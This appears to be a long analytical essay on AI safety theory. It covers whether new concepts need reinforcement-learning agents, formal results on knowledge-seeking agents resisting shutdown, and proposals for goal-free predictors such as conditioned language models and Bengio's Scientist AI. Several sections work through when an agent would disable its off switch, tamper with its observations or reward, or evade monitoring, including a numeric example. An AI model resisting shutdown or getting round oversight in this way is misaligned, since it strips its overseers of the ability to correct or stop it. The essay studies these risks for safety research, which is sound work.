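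He compares building a set of useful concepts to winning a video game. In both, every move affects the later ones, so the number of possibilities grows exponentially. You may get early hints, but you only find out in hindsight whether you were on the right track. He concludes that the only reliable method is to apply reinforcement learning to thoughts, by trying things repeatedly and learning which strategies work.

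The comparison makes a good case for trial and error, but it doesn't show what the reward has to be. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' system learns by reinforcement which thoughts are useful, yet it never gets a reward for changing anything outside the computation. Byrnes's argument, if right, rules out a system that learns only by gradient descent on its prediction errors, but not one that makes choices in pursuit of a very narrow goal.

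Byrnes has another reason to doubt that narrow choosers would be enough: research is hard to divide into small tasks for processes that know nothing about the overall project. When he worked on teams that invented devices, he sketched algorithms one day and read laser specifications another, although he wasn't the best person at either. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, or a second look at what the users needed, and a process that knew only about the laser would have missed it. He also asks how anyone could have divided up in advance Claude Shannon's task of inventing the concept of information entropy, which Shannon introduced in 1948. This is only one engineer's experience and one famous case, but it fits the common observation that large projects are hard to split up. It suggests that the chooser would have to know what the whole project was for,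 but not that it would care about anything beyond finishing it.

In 2021 Byrnes wrote that he was mostly confused by someone's recent attempt to talk him back into pure supervised learning, though he found some of the ideas intriguing. In a comment under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he said he still believed reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous capabilities, but that the question was unsettled. He added that training a model on human ratings of its answers didn't count as the kind he meant, because it was only a finishing step, whereas reinforcement is central to the brain.

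### The missing linear algebra

Byrnes's more recent *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) considers whether a language model could learn to keep improving by imitating an agent that does. The weights of game-playing agents such as AlphaZero change continually as they practise. Suppose engineers trained a language model to imitate everything such an agent does while it improves, then froze the model's weights, as companies normally do. To keep improving in the same way, the frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary activity, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice. He calls this a narrow point and warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't possibly reach superintelligence.

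In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training a model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The trained model would then be asked linear algebra questions, with several textbooks on the subject to read alongside each one. The textbooks wouldn't directly answer the questions. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though nobody has tried the experiment.

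He expects this because the model processes its text through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. You can't make sense of eigenvectors before you understand matrix multiplication, and each such step needs later layers than the one before, so the model would run out of layers. For the next token it would start again with the same weights and the same books, which it still couldn't understand. A student would also be lost at first, but her brain would change as she studied, and after a few weeks the same sentences would mean something to her.

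One participant objected that the model can write notes to itself. The last layer's results can go into a sentence that the first layer then reads, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its early layers and to notice when an explanation isn't helping. Byrnes replied that notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass. The objector agreed that current models are bad at this, and after the exchange thought the idea somewhat less likely to work, but still plausible. Whether it would work depends on how much of a new concept can fit into a short passage of text, and without the experiment there is little evidence either way.

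Byrnes offers indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts. But companies might buy data because it is cheaper than having a model work everything out itself, and reports about particular models go out of date within months. These models have also had reinforcement training on top of prediction, so we can't conclude from their successes that prediction alone is enough, or from their failures that reinforcement is the missing ingredient.

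In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that language models might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter, just as chess engines get better every year and still aren't going to take over the world. He now includes models with extensive reinforcement training in the term "language model", and still expects them to be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. So he doubts that adding reinforcement learning to a language model will be enough to reach human-level intelligence, though he still expects that a brain-like combination of a predictive world-model and reinforcement learning could. He has never published his full case against language models and doesn't plan to, so his doubt is hard for others to assess.

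The linear algebra argument is about frozen weights, but weights can change without an agent. A program could collect new text and run gradient descent on it in an endless loop. Byrnes allows that something like this might work, but he would credit the learning to the loop and not to imitation. Another participant pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning. Neither the loop nor the second network has to look ahead and choose what to study, because a fixed rule could feed in one page after another. To show that this would fail, Byrnes would need his earlier argument that finding new concepts takes trial and error over thoughts.

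## Why an agent that seeks knowledge might resist being switched off

Suppose Byrnes is right that new concepts come from trial and error over thoughts, and that whatever does the trying is an agent that wants to learn. The agent can't learn anything after someone switches it off. If it knows about the switch and looks ahead, it therefore has a reason to stop people from using the switch, even though it doesn't hate people or fear death.

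The general argument comes from Steve Omohundro's 2008 work on "basic AI drives" and Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) cites both for the idea that a drive for self-preservation would lead an intelligent agent to resist termination. Self-preservation is an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps an agent achieve almost any other goal.

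An agent that wants to understand earthquakes, for instance, needs to be running when the next one strikes. More processors would let it test models faster, and more seismometers would give it observations it can't get by thinking. It would learn less about earthquakes if people took away its instruments or rewrote it to study something else. It therefore has reasons to stay on, gather computing power and instruments, and prevent interference, even though nobody gave it these goals.

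An agent with a reason to resist being switched off won't necessarily do so. Someone halfway through a detective novel would rather you didn't take it away, but they won't hurt you to keep it, because they care about other things too. An agent that cares only about learning would have no reason to leave the switch alone, except that trying to disable it might mean learning less.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument in 2021. They assume an agent that knows exactly how its environment works, can see the environment's full current state and always acts optimally. The environment has a finite number of states, and the reward depends on the state. Suppose one action turns the agent off for good, while another lets it settle permanently in any of three other states. If these four final states are each given a different reward, being off has the highest reward in only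 a quarter of the possible orderings. In the rest, an agent that cares mainly about the long run will avoid being turned off.

Their theorem describes what most possible goals would favour. It doesn't show that training picks goals at random, or that trained systems act optimally. A goal of learning also doesn't quite fit the theorem, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already knows. But we don't need the theorem for this goal. An agent that is off gains no information, and the expected information gain from an observation is never negative, so no future can rank below being off.

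### How the horizon, the risk and the cost decide

Suppose an agent gains 1 bit of information a day. Each morning, before it starts work, there is a 10% chance that people shut it down permanently. Before the first morning, it can disable the off switch, but it would forgo 2 bits by doing so, perhaps because this takes time away from research.

If it complies, the chance that it is still running on day *k* is 0.9^k. Over *T* days it can therefore expect to gain

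0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^T = 9(1 − 0.9^T) bits.

If it disables the switch, it gains *T* − 2 bits.

| Days the agent takes into account | Expected bits if it complies | Bits if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 30 | 8.6 | 28 |

An agent that looks six days ahead will leave the switch alone, but one that looks seven days ahead will disable it. Disabling the switch yields another bit every day, while complying never yields more than 9 bits in total.

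The agent should disable the switch whenever it expects to lose more bits to shutdown than it would lose by disabling the switch. If the risk of shutdown were 1% each morning, the agent would first do this with a horizon of 21 days. At 50%, it would do so with a horizon of three days. Making the switch harder to disable gives only limited protection. If disabling it meant giving up 10 bits instead of 2, an agent facing the original 10% risk would still do it with a horizon of 18 days.

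The attempt might also fail if people notice it and immediately shut the agent down for good. A 5% chance of this is enough to make complying the better choice for an agent with a seven-day horizon, but with a 30-day horizon the chance would have to be about 65%. Monitoring therefore works much better against an agent with a short horizon.

Many agents also give less weight to later gains. If each day counts 80% as much as the day before, complying is worth 3.2 bits and disabling is worth 3.0, even with no limit on the number of days.

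A narrow question has a similar effect to a short horizon, because an agent can't gain more information about a question than the uncertainty it started with. The uncertainty about the broken lamp was 1.5 bits, so an agent that wanted to know only what was wrong with the lamp would never give up 2 bits to stay on. The limit is far higher for an agent that wants to understand the whole world.

Whether the agent resists shutdown also depends on whose knowledge it cares about. If it wants somebody to have the knowledge, not necessarily itself, then shutdown doesn't set back its goal as long as people keep its notes and immediately start an equally good successor. It might welcome a better replacement, but it would still have a reason to resist if people wanted to end the whole project.

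The example assumes that the agent knows about the switch, though Cohen and Hutter doubt that an inner agent would. It also assumes that the agent can disable the switch, adds up its gains over several days, and learns nothing from people wanting to stop it. Researchers use a model called the off-switch game to study agents that do learn from this.

### Agents that want only knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau developed a mathematical theory of agents whose only goal is knowledge. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

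In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) kept most of AIXI's design but replaced its reward with the goal of exploring the whole world optimally. He describes the result as halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, a theoretical predictor that weighs programs as AIXI does but takes no actions.

There are two main ways to define the goal. An entropy-seeking agent looks for histories of observations that it thought unlikely. As *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, it maximises the expected value of −log ξ(h) up to the end of a fixed lifetime, where ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's weighted mixture of programs gave in advance to its history *h*. An information-seeking agent maximises its expected information gain, where the unknown *θ* is now the program that generates its world.

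Suppose an agent thinks eight programs are equally likely, and four of them predict that a button will turn a light red while the other four predict green. Pressing the button will rule out four programs, which is a gain of one bit by either definition. But the entropy-seeker also counts noise as a gain, so it has the noisy-TV problem. In an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent had this defect. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

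Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter therefore worked out the information-seeking version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They proved that this agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and doesn't mistake noise for information. They also showed that it avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape.

The result about traps bears most directly on shutdown. A trap is a situation in which the agent will observe the same thing whatever it does, so it can never gain more information. Permanent shutdown has the same effect. Orseau contrasted the knowledge-seeking agent with one that wants to predict its future observations correctly, which might jump into a trap because its predictions would then be perfect. Both goals sound like "understand the world", but they can lead to opposite attitudes to being switched off.

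AIXI and its relatives may be able to predict some kinds of shutdown, even though in the mathematics their computation happens outside the environment. Orseau argued that such an agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its body, because its sensors and motors are part of the environment. By the same reasoning, it could predict that someone will cut the power to its cameras. Orseau was less confident about cases in which something in the environment alters the agent's program or memory.

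The theory gives good support to the instrumental argument's claim that a knowledge-seeker will try to stay on if it recognises the switch and has more to learn within its lifetime. It gives no support to the claim that such an agent will gather processors, since the theory's ideal agents already have unlimited computing power. It also doesn't show how good a real agent would be at avoiding being switched off.

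Curiosity can be dangerous for the agent too. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied reward-seekers guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any computable environment. Under one assumption about the environment, they proved that such an agent is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated eventually. To be sure that it hasn't missed anything better, it has to keep trying things, and some of them are fatal. A knowledge-seeker that avoids traps is more careful, but it can only avoid the traps it foresees.

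### Tampering with one's own senses

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what ideal agents would do if they could alter their own observations. They called any mechanism for doing this a delusion box. A simple example is a photograph that a robot tapes over its own camera.

A reward-seeking agent will use the box to give itself the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so, at the latest, when its probability that the box exists exceeds

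1/(2 − r̄),

where *r̄* is the reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it expects 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure.

An agent that is rewarded for each correct prediction will also use the box, to give itself something easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent will not, because it already knows what it would put in the box and so would learn nothing from it. Orseau said in the interview that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge.

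Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to overwrite the agents' code. For a reward-seeker that already gives itself the maximum reward, the only remaining threat is a change to its code. In the simplified case they analyse, its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original program. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a similar danger, in which reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how it gets its reward.

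The prediction-seeker also becomes a survival agent, but to notice threats it has to observe the real world, where it will make prediction errors. This result counts against the hope that a goal of accurate prediction is harmless. However, this agent plans its actions over many future predictions, which a network trained on fixed text has no obvious reason to do.

The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, but it needs new information as well. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine, since it is the only one of their agents that does what its designers intended. This is not very reassuring for people who want to be able to switch it off, because a knowledge-seeker would keep investigating the world they live in, whereas a deluded agent might be content to hide somewhere safe. Ring and Orseau support many of their claims with informal arguments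 rather than proofs.

### Death as a missing observation

Martin, Everitt and Hutter analyse shutdown more rigorously, though for agents that seek reward. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. Some of the programs that AIXI considers might stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death:

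L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action),

where ν(e | history, action) is the probability of observing *e* next in environment *ν*. In the shutdown example, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe tomorrow morning add up to 0.9, so *L* is 0.1.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that the agent will behave as if death were a state it can never leave, with a reward of zero forever. The agent therefore prefers staying alive only if it values doing so at more than zero. If it knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero, it will avoid any action that leads to certain, immediate death when rewards are never negative, and take such an action whenever it can when rewards are always negative.

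If each day of running in the shutdown example counted as −1 instead of +1, then over six days complying would be worth −4.2 and disabling the switch would be worth −8. The agent would do best to switch itself off immediately and score 0. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it does here because being switched off still counts as 0.

The way designers score a predictor could affect whether it resists being switched off. Suppose the predictor is an agent that plans over its whole lifetime. A point for every correct guess gives it a reason to stay on, while a penalty for every error gives it a reason to prefer being off, since it would then make no errors. Someone who cares only about accuracy might see the two scoring rules as interchangeable. An agent that seeks information also has a reason to stay on, because its expected gains are never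 negative.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to end itself. If it could die only by provoking people into destroying it, for example, it might do something terrible.

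The paper's other main result is that AIXI grows more confident over time that it will survive, whatever the true risk. It never observes its own death, so it treats every morning it survives as evidence of safety. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to a 10% risk of death each morning and to no risk at all. Each morning it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 30 mornings that hypothesis's probability has fallen from 50% to 4%.

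At the start, if this agent looks 30 days ahead, it expects to lose 10.7 bits to shutdown, so it will give up 2 bits to disable the switch. After 30 mornings, it expects to lose only 0.9 bits over the next 30 days, so it will leave the switch alone. This protection comes too late if the agent can reach the switch on the first day. It would also take longer to develop in an agent that had read about off-switches and started out nearly certain that it had one. AIXI doesn't lose its belief in dangers it has always avoided, such as a cliff it has never jumped off.

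### Whether useful research can come without these drives

An agent might also acquire these drives as habits, without calculating what it would lose by being shut down. Karnofsky (2023) discusses this with Soares, a MIRI researcher, in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares argues that training an AI to do important new research would, by default, make it pursue dangerous instrumental goals before it had learned to behave safely.

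They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it could disempower humanity, pursues goals such as gaining resources and avoiding being turned off, and doesn't reliably refrain from obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that rewarding an AI for ever more impressive results would probably make it dangerous in this way. They disagreed about whether gentler training would do the same.

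Karnofsky chose an example he considered relatively safe. Engineers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, then use around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like Alice, an AI-safety researcher. Alice makes plans and removes obstacles, but she wouldn't murder anyone to get a bigger computer. Both men thought a perfect imitation of her should be safe.

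Soares expects the model to imitate the wrong things about Alice. It will first learn easy things, such as that her favourite colour is blue, or that she moves on to another neuron when she has finished examining one. Eventually only hard predictions will remain, such as what she will do when she has decoded every neuron in a network and has to work out how they fit together. As with the mathematician in the earlier example, the model will have to do something like what she does, including reconsidering her aims, looking for more general knowledge and clearing away obstacles. A model without these habits would wander, perhaps decoding the first neuron again.

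Soares thinks Alice's restraint would be harder to learn than her ability to overcome obstacles. Human writing is full of people overcoming obstacles, but it contains few reliable examples of what a decent person does when she could take over the world. Her ordinary good behaviour doesn't reveal much either, because someone secretly planning to take over the world would also avoid robbing and killing passers-by. The model will also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. If it is bad at getting things done, it will detect that it is stuck and correct itself, but nothing similar will correct a failure of restraint. Soares was about 85% confident in this view.

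Karnofsky thinks the danger is real but much less likely. He doubts that research requires so much reflection on one's goals, and can imagine a system that does excellent safety research while being dumb in many other ways. He also thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do anything egregiously awful.

Soares says his confidence comes from imagining training runs in detail and arguing both sides, which makes it hard for anyone else to check. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a safety paper as good as some that Karnofsky listed. Karnofsky said he should change his own mind if AIs often wrote papers as interesting as the average one in *Science* or *Nature* but nothing comparable on safety. Soares warned that they might not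 agree about which papers counted.

John Wentworth, another AI-safety researcher, partly agrees with Soares. He once spent several weeks trying to prove a result, decided it was false, and had to ask himself why he had wanted it and how else he could get the same benefit. An AI might treat its instructions the same way. Suppose people ask it to work out how to build a machine that always lets them correct it, and it finds that this is impossible as stated. It will ask what the request was for and look for another way to achieve that purpose. If it has slightly misunderstood it, it may well find a loophole.

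However, Wentworth gives the argument much less weight than Soares does. He thinks that the slowest part of research is finding useful models among an exponentially large number of possibilities, and that competent researchers are fairly quick to replace the ones that turn out to be wrong. If so, an AI might do a lot of valuable searching without often questioning its own goals. (He still considers Karnofsky's training example "pretty doomed", partly because it could fail in so many other ways.)

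One reviewer of the exchange points out that Karnofsky seems to rely on the imitation being imperfect. It has to be good enough to do Alice's research but not good enough to copy her independence, and it isn't clear that any system would meet both conditions. This worry is fair, but Soares hasn't fully supported his argument either. Many successful scientists have never thought very hard about their ultimate goals, and wanting to keep one's options open in a research project is very different from wanting to stop people from using an off switch.

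If Soares is right, a short horizon might not protect people. The agent in the worked example leaves the switch alone when it would lose more than it gained by disabling it. An agent with a general habit of removing obstacles might disable the switch without making that comparison.

### Getting the knowledge out of a predictor

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building a predictor and reading out what it has learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a central difficulty with this approach. Suppose engineers train a model to predict what security cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage looks fine, and the engineers need a way to train it to report the tampering, a problem known as ELK.

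In a 2023 post, Byrnes explained why he doesn't work on ELK or three related approaches. He thinks an AI can produce important new ideas only if it is trying to figure something out, and that this trying is itself dangerous. A method for reading out an AI's knowledge can find only what the AI already knows. If Byrnes is right, a predictor with no agent in it won't contain an important new idea, such as a way to make advanced AI safe. If an agent has produced the idea, people were already running that agent before they read anything out, and it may have had the time and a reason to interfere with its off switch.

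This objection is strongest for new concepts. Knowing whether someone tampered with a camera doesn't require a new concept, and an ordinary predictor might well represent the answer. Reading out a model's knowledge could also be useful if the model contains an agent, because the model might represent what that agent is about to do. Engineers who could read this reliably and checked often enough would have a chance to use the off-switch before the agent disabled it.

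## The view that prediction without an agent is enough

When Byrnes objects to reading knowledge out of a predictor, he assumes that the predictor won't contain important new ideas unless an agent found them. Other researchers think a predictor could produce a lot of new work if people asked it the right questions, with nothing inside it trying to achieve anything.

### Steering a predictor by its prompt

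Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worked out how people might use a very capable language model as a predictor. They compare the model to a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process in which events lead people to write text, which companies then collect and filter. What people write depends on what is going on around them, so a model that predicts their text well needs to represent much more than the writer.

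On this view, a prompt works like an observation. The model predicts what would probably come next if that text had really turned up in its data. Suppose a user enters a note in which a researcher starts a project, followed by the heading of her report from a year later. To continue the text, the model has to predict what she did in between. The user gets a guess at a year's research, even though the model never had the goal of doing research.

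This method is limited because users can specify only what the model would observe. They can ask about a world in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but, as in the ELK problem, someone may have tampered with the camera. The model may also explain the observation in an unexpected way. Given a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, and little other information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family. If its data also showed that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

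Hubinger and colleagues assume the predictor is myopic, meaning it makes each guess as accurate as possible and never picks an early guess to make later ones easier. A predictor that isn't myopic might steer a story into endless repetition because repetition is easy to predict. They don't expect a myopic predictor to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would.

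Hubinger and colleagues thought prediction was the easiest objective to instil in a model because it is so simple. Guessing the next observation requires no account of human values, and the data always supply the right answer. But they list other kinds of system that could also score well in training, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy and a deceptive agent that seeks power. They say that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, we can't safely use it for anything.

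They wrote this in January 2023 and were already unsure whether their account fitted models trained further on human ratings. Companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the account probably fits base models better than finished products.

### When the predicted author is an AI

The problem that most worried Hubinger and colleagues was that a predictor might predict the output of another AI without its users realising. Suppose a user asks for a paper from some future year that solves a hard problem in AI safety. The predictor expects AIs to write 10% of that year's papers on the subject. It also expects 20% of the AI papers to contain such a solution, but only 1% of the human ones. The probability that an AI wrote the requested paper is then

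(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 69%.

The better the work a user asks for, the more likely the predictor is to imitate an AI. If that AI would have hidden something harmful in the work, an accurate prediction will contain it too. The same applies when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because trusting the reasoning means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting.

Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy was to write prompts that point clearly to human authors. For example, a user could date the paper to 2015, when an AI could not have written it. But researchers in 2015 were less likely to solve the problem, so the model might predict an ordinary paper. They considered careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models, but did not claim that it would produce work far beyond that level.

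### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. A forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate if published. But the 99% forecast has a lower average error (a log loss of 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the 10% forecast) because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict.

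If engineers compare predictors by the accuracy of their published forecasts, they will keep the one whose forecast ruins the bank. Gradient descent on the outcomes would not make this comparison, and could converge on either figure depending on where it started. Abram Demski's *Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about the danger that a machine built to predict could learn to manipulate the world.

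Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle as a way round this problem. In one version, people usually read the forecast, but a random device occasionally hides it before anyone can, and only these unread forecasts count towards the oracle's score. If the bank has a 10% chance of failing when nobody sees a forecast, then 10% is the best answer, because an unread forecast can't start a panic.

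The disadvantage is that each answer describes a world in which nobody read it. If everyone in a city asks which road will be empty tomorrow, the counterfactual answer will send them all to the same road and cause a traffic jam. Byrnes also points out that a locked-away forecast might still affect events through a side channel, an unintended physical route from a computation to the outside world.

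### Byrnes's three precautions

Byrnes wants a world-model for use inside a larger machine, not an oracle for people to consult, so he tries to remove the incentive during training. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* recommends three precautions.

The first is to train on postdiction, in which the learner guesses facts it can no longer affect. Suppose you board a train at 8:00 and predict that it will arrive before the scheduled 9:00, but it arrives at 9:15. To learn from that prediction, you would have to return to what you knew at 8:00 and ask how you should have reasoned. If your forecasts could influence the driver, learning this way might teach you to make manipulative forecasts. A postdictive learner would instead guess something like the time now showing on the station clock.

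Byrnes thinks this training also produces long-range forecasts, because some expectations cover a long period. Someone driving to a shop for bread expects the whole trip to go a certain way. When they see a "closed" sign, the surprise corrects their expectation about the trip as well as their guess about what would be on the door.

The protection doesn't cover every part of the machine he has in mind. Temporal-difference learning, which gave the small laser its value in the microscope example, corrects an estimate after the agent has acted on it, so a value estimate could influence the result that later confirms it.

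The second precaution is to calculate gradients only through the intended computation. Some memory chips have a flaw known as Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. If one setting of the weights happened to do this and changed the recorded error from 2.3 to 0, engineers who tried many settings and kept the one with the lowest recorded error would choose it. Backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients, uses the formula for the error, which still gives 2.3. In Byrnes's notation, where *θ* stands for the weights, backpropagation follows the slope of the intended error *f*(*θ*), while trial and error follows the recorded error *F*(*θ*).

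The flipped bits could also corrupt the gradient calculation. Byrnes grants this, but he sees nothing that would push the weights towards corrupting it more and more effectively. Engineers lose some of this protection if they use reinforcement to train the choice of thoughts, which Byrnes believes they must do to get new concepts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward a thought according to the score the computer records, so a thought that corrupted the score would be rewarded for it. But they use text that someone has already written, so the first precaution still holds.

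The third precaution is not to act on the learner's guesses without telling it. Byrnes imagines a postdictive learner that follows stock prices while people secretly watch its guesses. When it keeps expecting a price to rise and is surprised when it doesn't, they decide the stock is cheap and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it keeps expecting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falling prices.

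Suppose each price would otherwise be equally likely to rise or fall, and the buying raises the chance of a rise to 80%. Expecting a rise is then right 80% of the time, and expecting a fall only 50%, so the learner gradually stops expecting any stock to fall. Postdiction doesn't prevent this drift. Every price is already fixed when the learner guesses it, but the learner's earlier guesses affected later prices through the people watching.

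Nobody in this example is trying to make the forecasts come true, and neither is the learner. Byrnes couldn't immediately think of a catastrophe that would follow from it without sounding far-fetched, but he thought the effect was probably dangerous and almost certainly unwanted. He suggests three ways to avoid it:

- People leave the guesses alone until training is over, then study the finished model.
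- They read the guesses, but make sure that nothing they do as a result affects the learner's input.
- They tell the learner what they read, so that it can learn that the price rose because people saw its guess and bought the stock.

The second option would be hard to follow with a popular language model, since people publish text influenced by its answers and later models learn from that text. The third can fail because the learner may get the cause wrong at first, but Byrnes expects the learner to correct such mistakes as it would any others.

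### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most developed attempt to build a powerful predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the first version of the design, Scientist AI. It has a world-model that proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a question.

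The world-model weights theories by how short they are and how well they fit:

weight of theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory).

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The inference machine averages the theories' predictions by weight. Suppose two theories about a new drug remain, with equal weight, and one gives a 1% chance of liver damage while the other gives 41%. The machine should answer 21%. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the first theory and report 1%.

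Separating the world-model from the inference machine should also save data. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on games generated from the rules. In the same way, the inference machine could practise on examples the world-model generates. However, researchers had tried the proposed training methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

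The proposal defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. A program that estimates whether a photo shows a cat has no such preference if all its errors count the same, but it would have one if engineers gave cats twice the weight. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares his proposed predictor to the laws of physics, which don't favour any state of the world.

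A predictor trained on human writing might pick up human drives, so Bengio and colleagues changed the form of the data in their 2026 version. Their software would turn a doubtful claim into a true record that someone made it, such as "the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards." The predictor would also have to estimate whether the claim was true, as one possible explanation of why someone wrote it. Users could then ask whether something is true, instead of what a person would say about it. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

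This partly solves the problem of imitating future AIs. A user who asks how likely a drug is to be toxic gets a probability rather than a passage by a predicted author. But a user who wants a whole research paper still has to ask the predictor what someone would write, or have another system write the paper and ask the predictor to check its claims.

The 2026 design also includes an Explainer, which chooses statements for the predictor to consider before it answers. For a mathematical conjecture, it might suggest a proof sketch, and the predictor would then estimate how likely each step is to be true. Choices like this led Yudkowsky to say that an oracle needs goals. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation. It could use a learned rule rather than goals, like the router in a mixture-of-experts model, though the design doesn't show that this would be enough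 for hard research.

### How Scientist AI would choose experiments

A scientist also has to decide which experiments to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a separate network that suggests experiments, with more informative ones suggested more often. In the broken lamp example, the expected information gain was 1 bit from trying a new bulb, 0.81 bits from checking the other lamps and zero from tossing a coin. If the network suggested experiments in proportion to these gains, it would suggest the bulb 55% of the time, the other lamps 45% of the time and the coin never.

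Calculating the gain exactly for every experiment would take too long, so another network learns to estimate it from imaginary trials. The software picks an experiment, draws a theory from the world-model and then draws an outcome according to that theory. It computes

log₂ [P(outcome | theory, experiment) / P(outcome | experiment)].

Suppose the experiment is to check the other lamps and the theory is that the fuse has blown. The other lamps will be dark, which has a probability of 100% under this theory but only 25% overall. The ratio is 4, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the theory is a burned-out bulb or a broken switch, the other lamps will work, and the same calculation gives 0.42 bits. Over many trials the average is 0.81 bits, the same information gain as before. People then carry out the chosen experiment and add its result to the data.

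The proposal presents this as evidence that research may not need an agent. But by the definition used here, the whole arrangement is a model-building agent, even though people do the physical work, because it selects experiments for the information they are expected to yield, and these choices determine what the world-model learns. Bengio's talk separates the predictor from the choice of experiments more clearly. He describes the predictor as a theoretical scientist that only tries to understand its data, and says people could use it later to plan experiments.

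This agent has much less reason to resist being switched off than the knowledge-seekers discussed earlier. Its score depends on one experiment at a time, so shutting it down afterwards doesn't lower that score. A single experiment could still be harmful, and tampering with its source of information might score well. The proposal would use another copy of Scientist AI to reject dangerous experiments, exclude tampering from the available experiments, and treat the AI's own computation as outside the world it reasons about.

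Experiments, like thoughts, can be more useful together than separately, so scoring them one at a time can undervalue them. Engineers could score whole research programmes instead, but that would lengthen the agent's planning horizon, and the system might then favour programmes that kept its laboratory running.

### Giving the predictor no stake in the outcome

Bengio warns against two ways a predictor in training could interact with the world. In the first, engineers keep training the predictor on errors in the forecasts it has already released. Biased forecasts could then reduce its later errors by leading people to give it more computing power. In the second, the predictor only anticipates such effects, but training still rewards it for them.

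Bengio and colleagues would prevent the first by training each predictor on a fixed set of data. Engineers could not choose between versions based on how the forecasts of each turned out after release. If people later observed a forecast's effects, they could add them to the next predictor's training data, much as Byrnes would tell his learner about the stock purchases.

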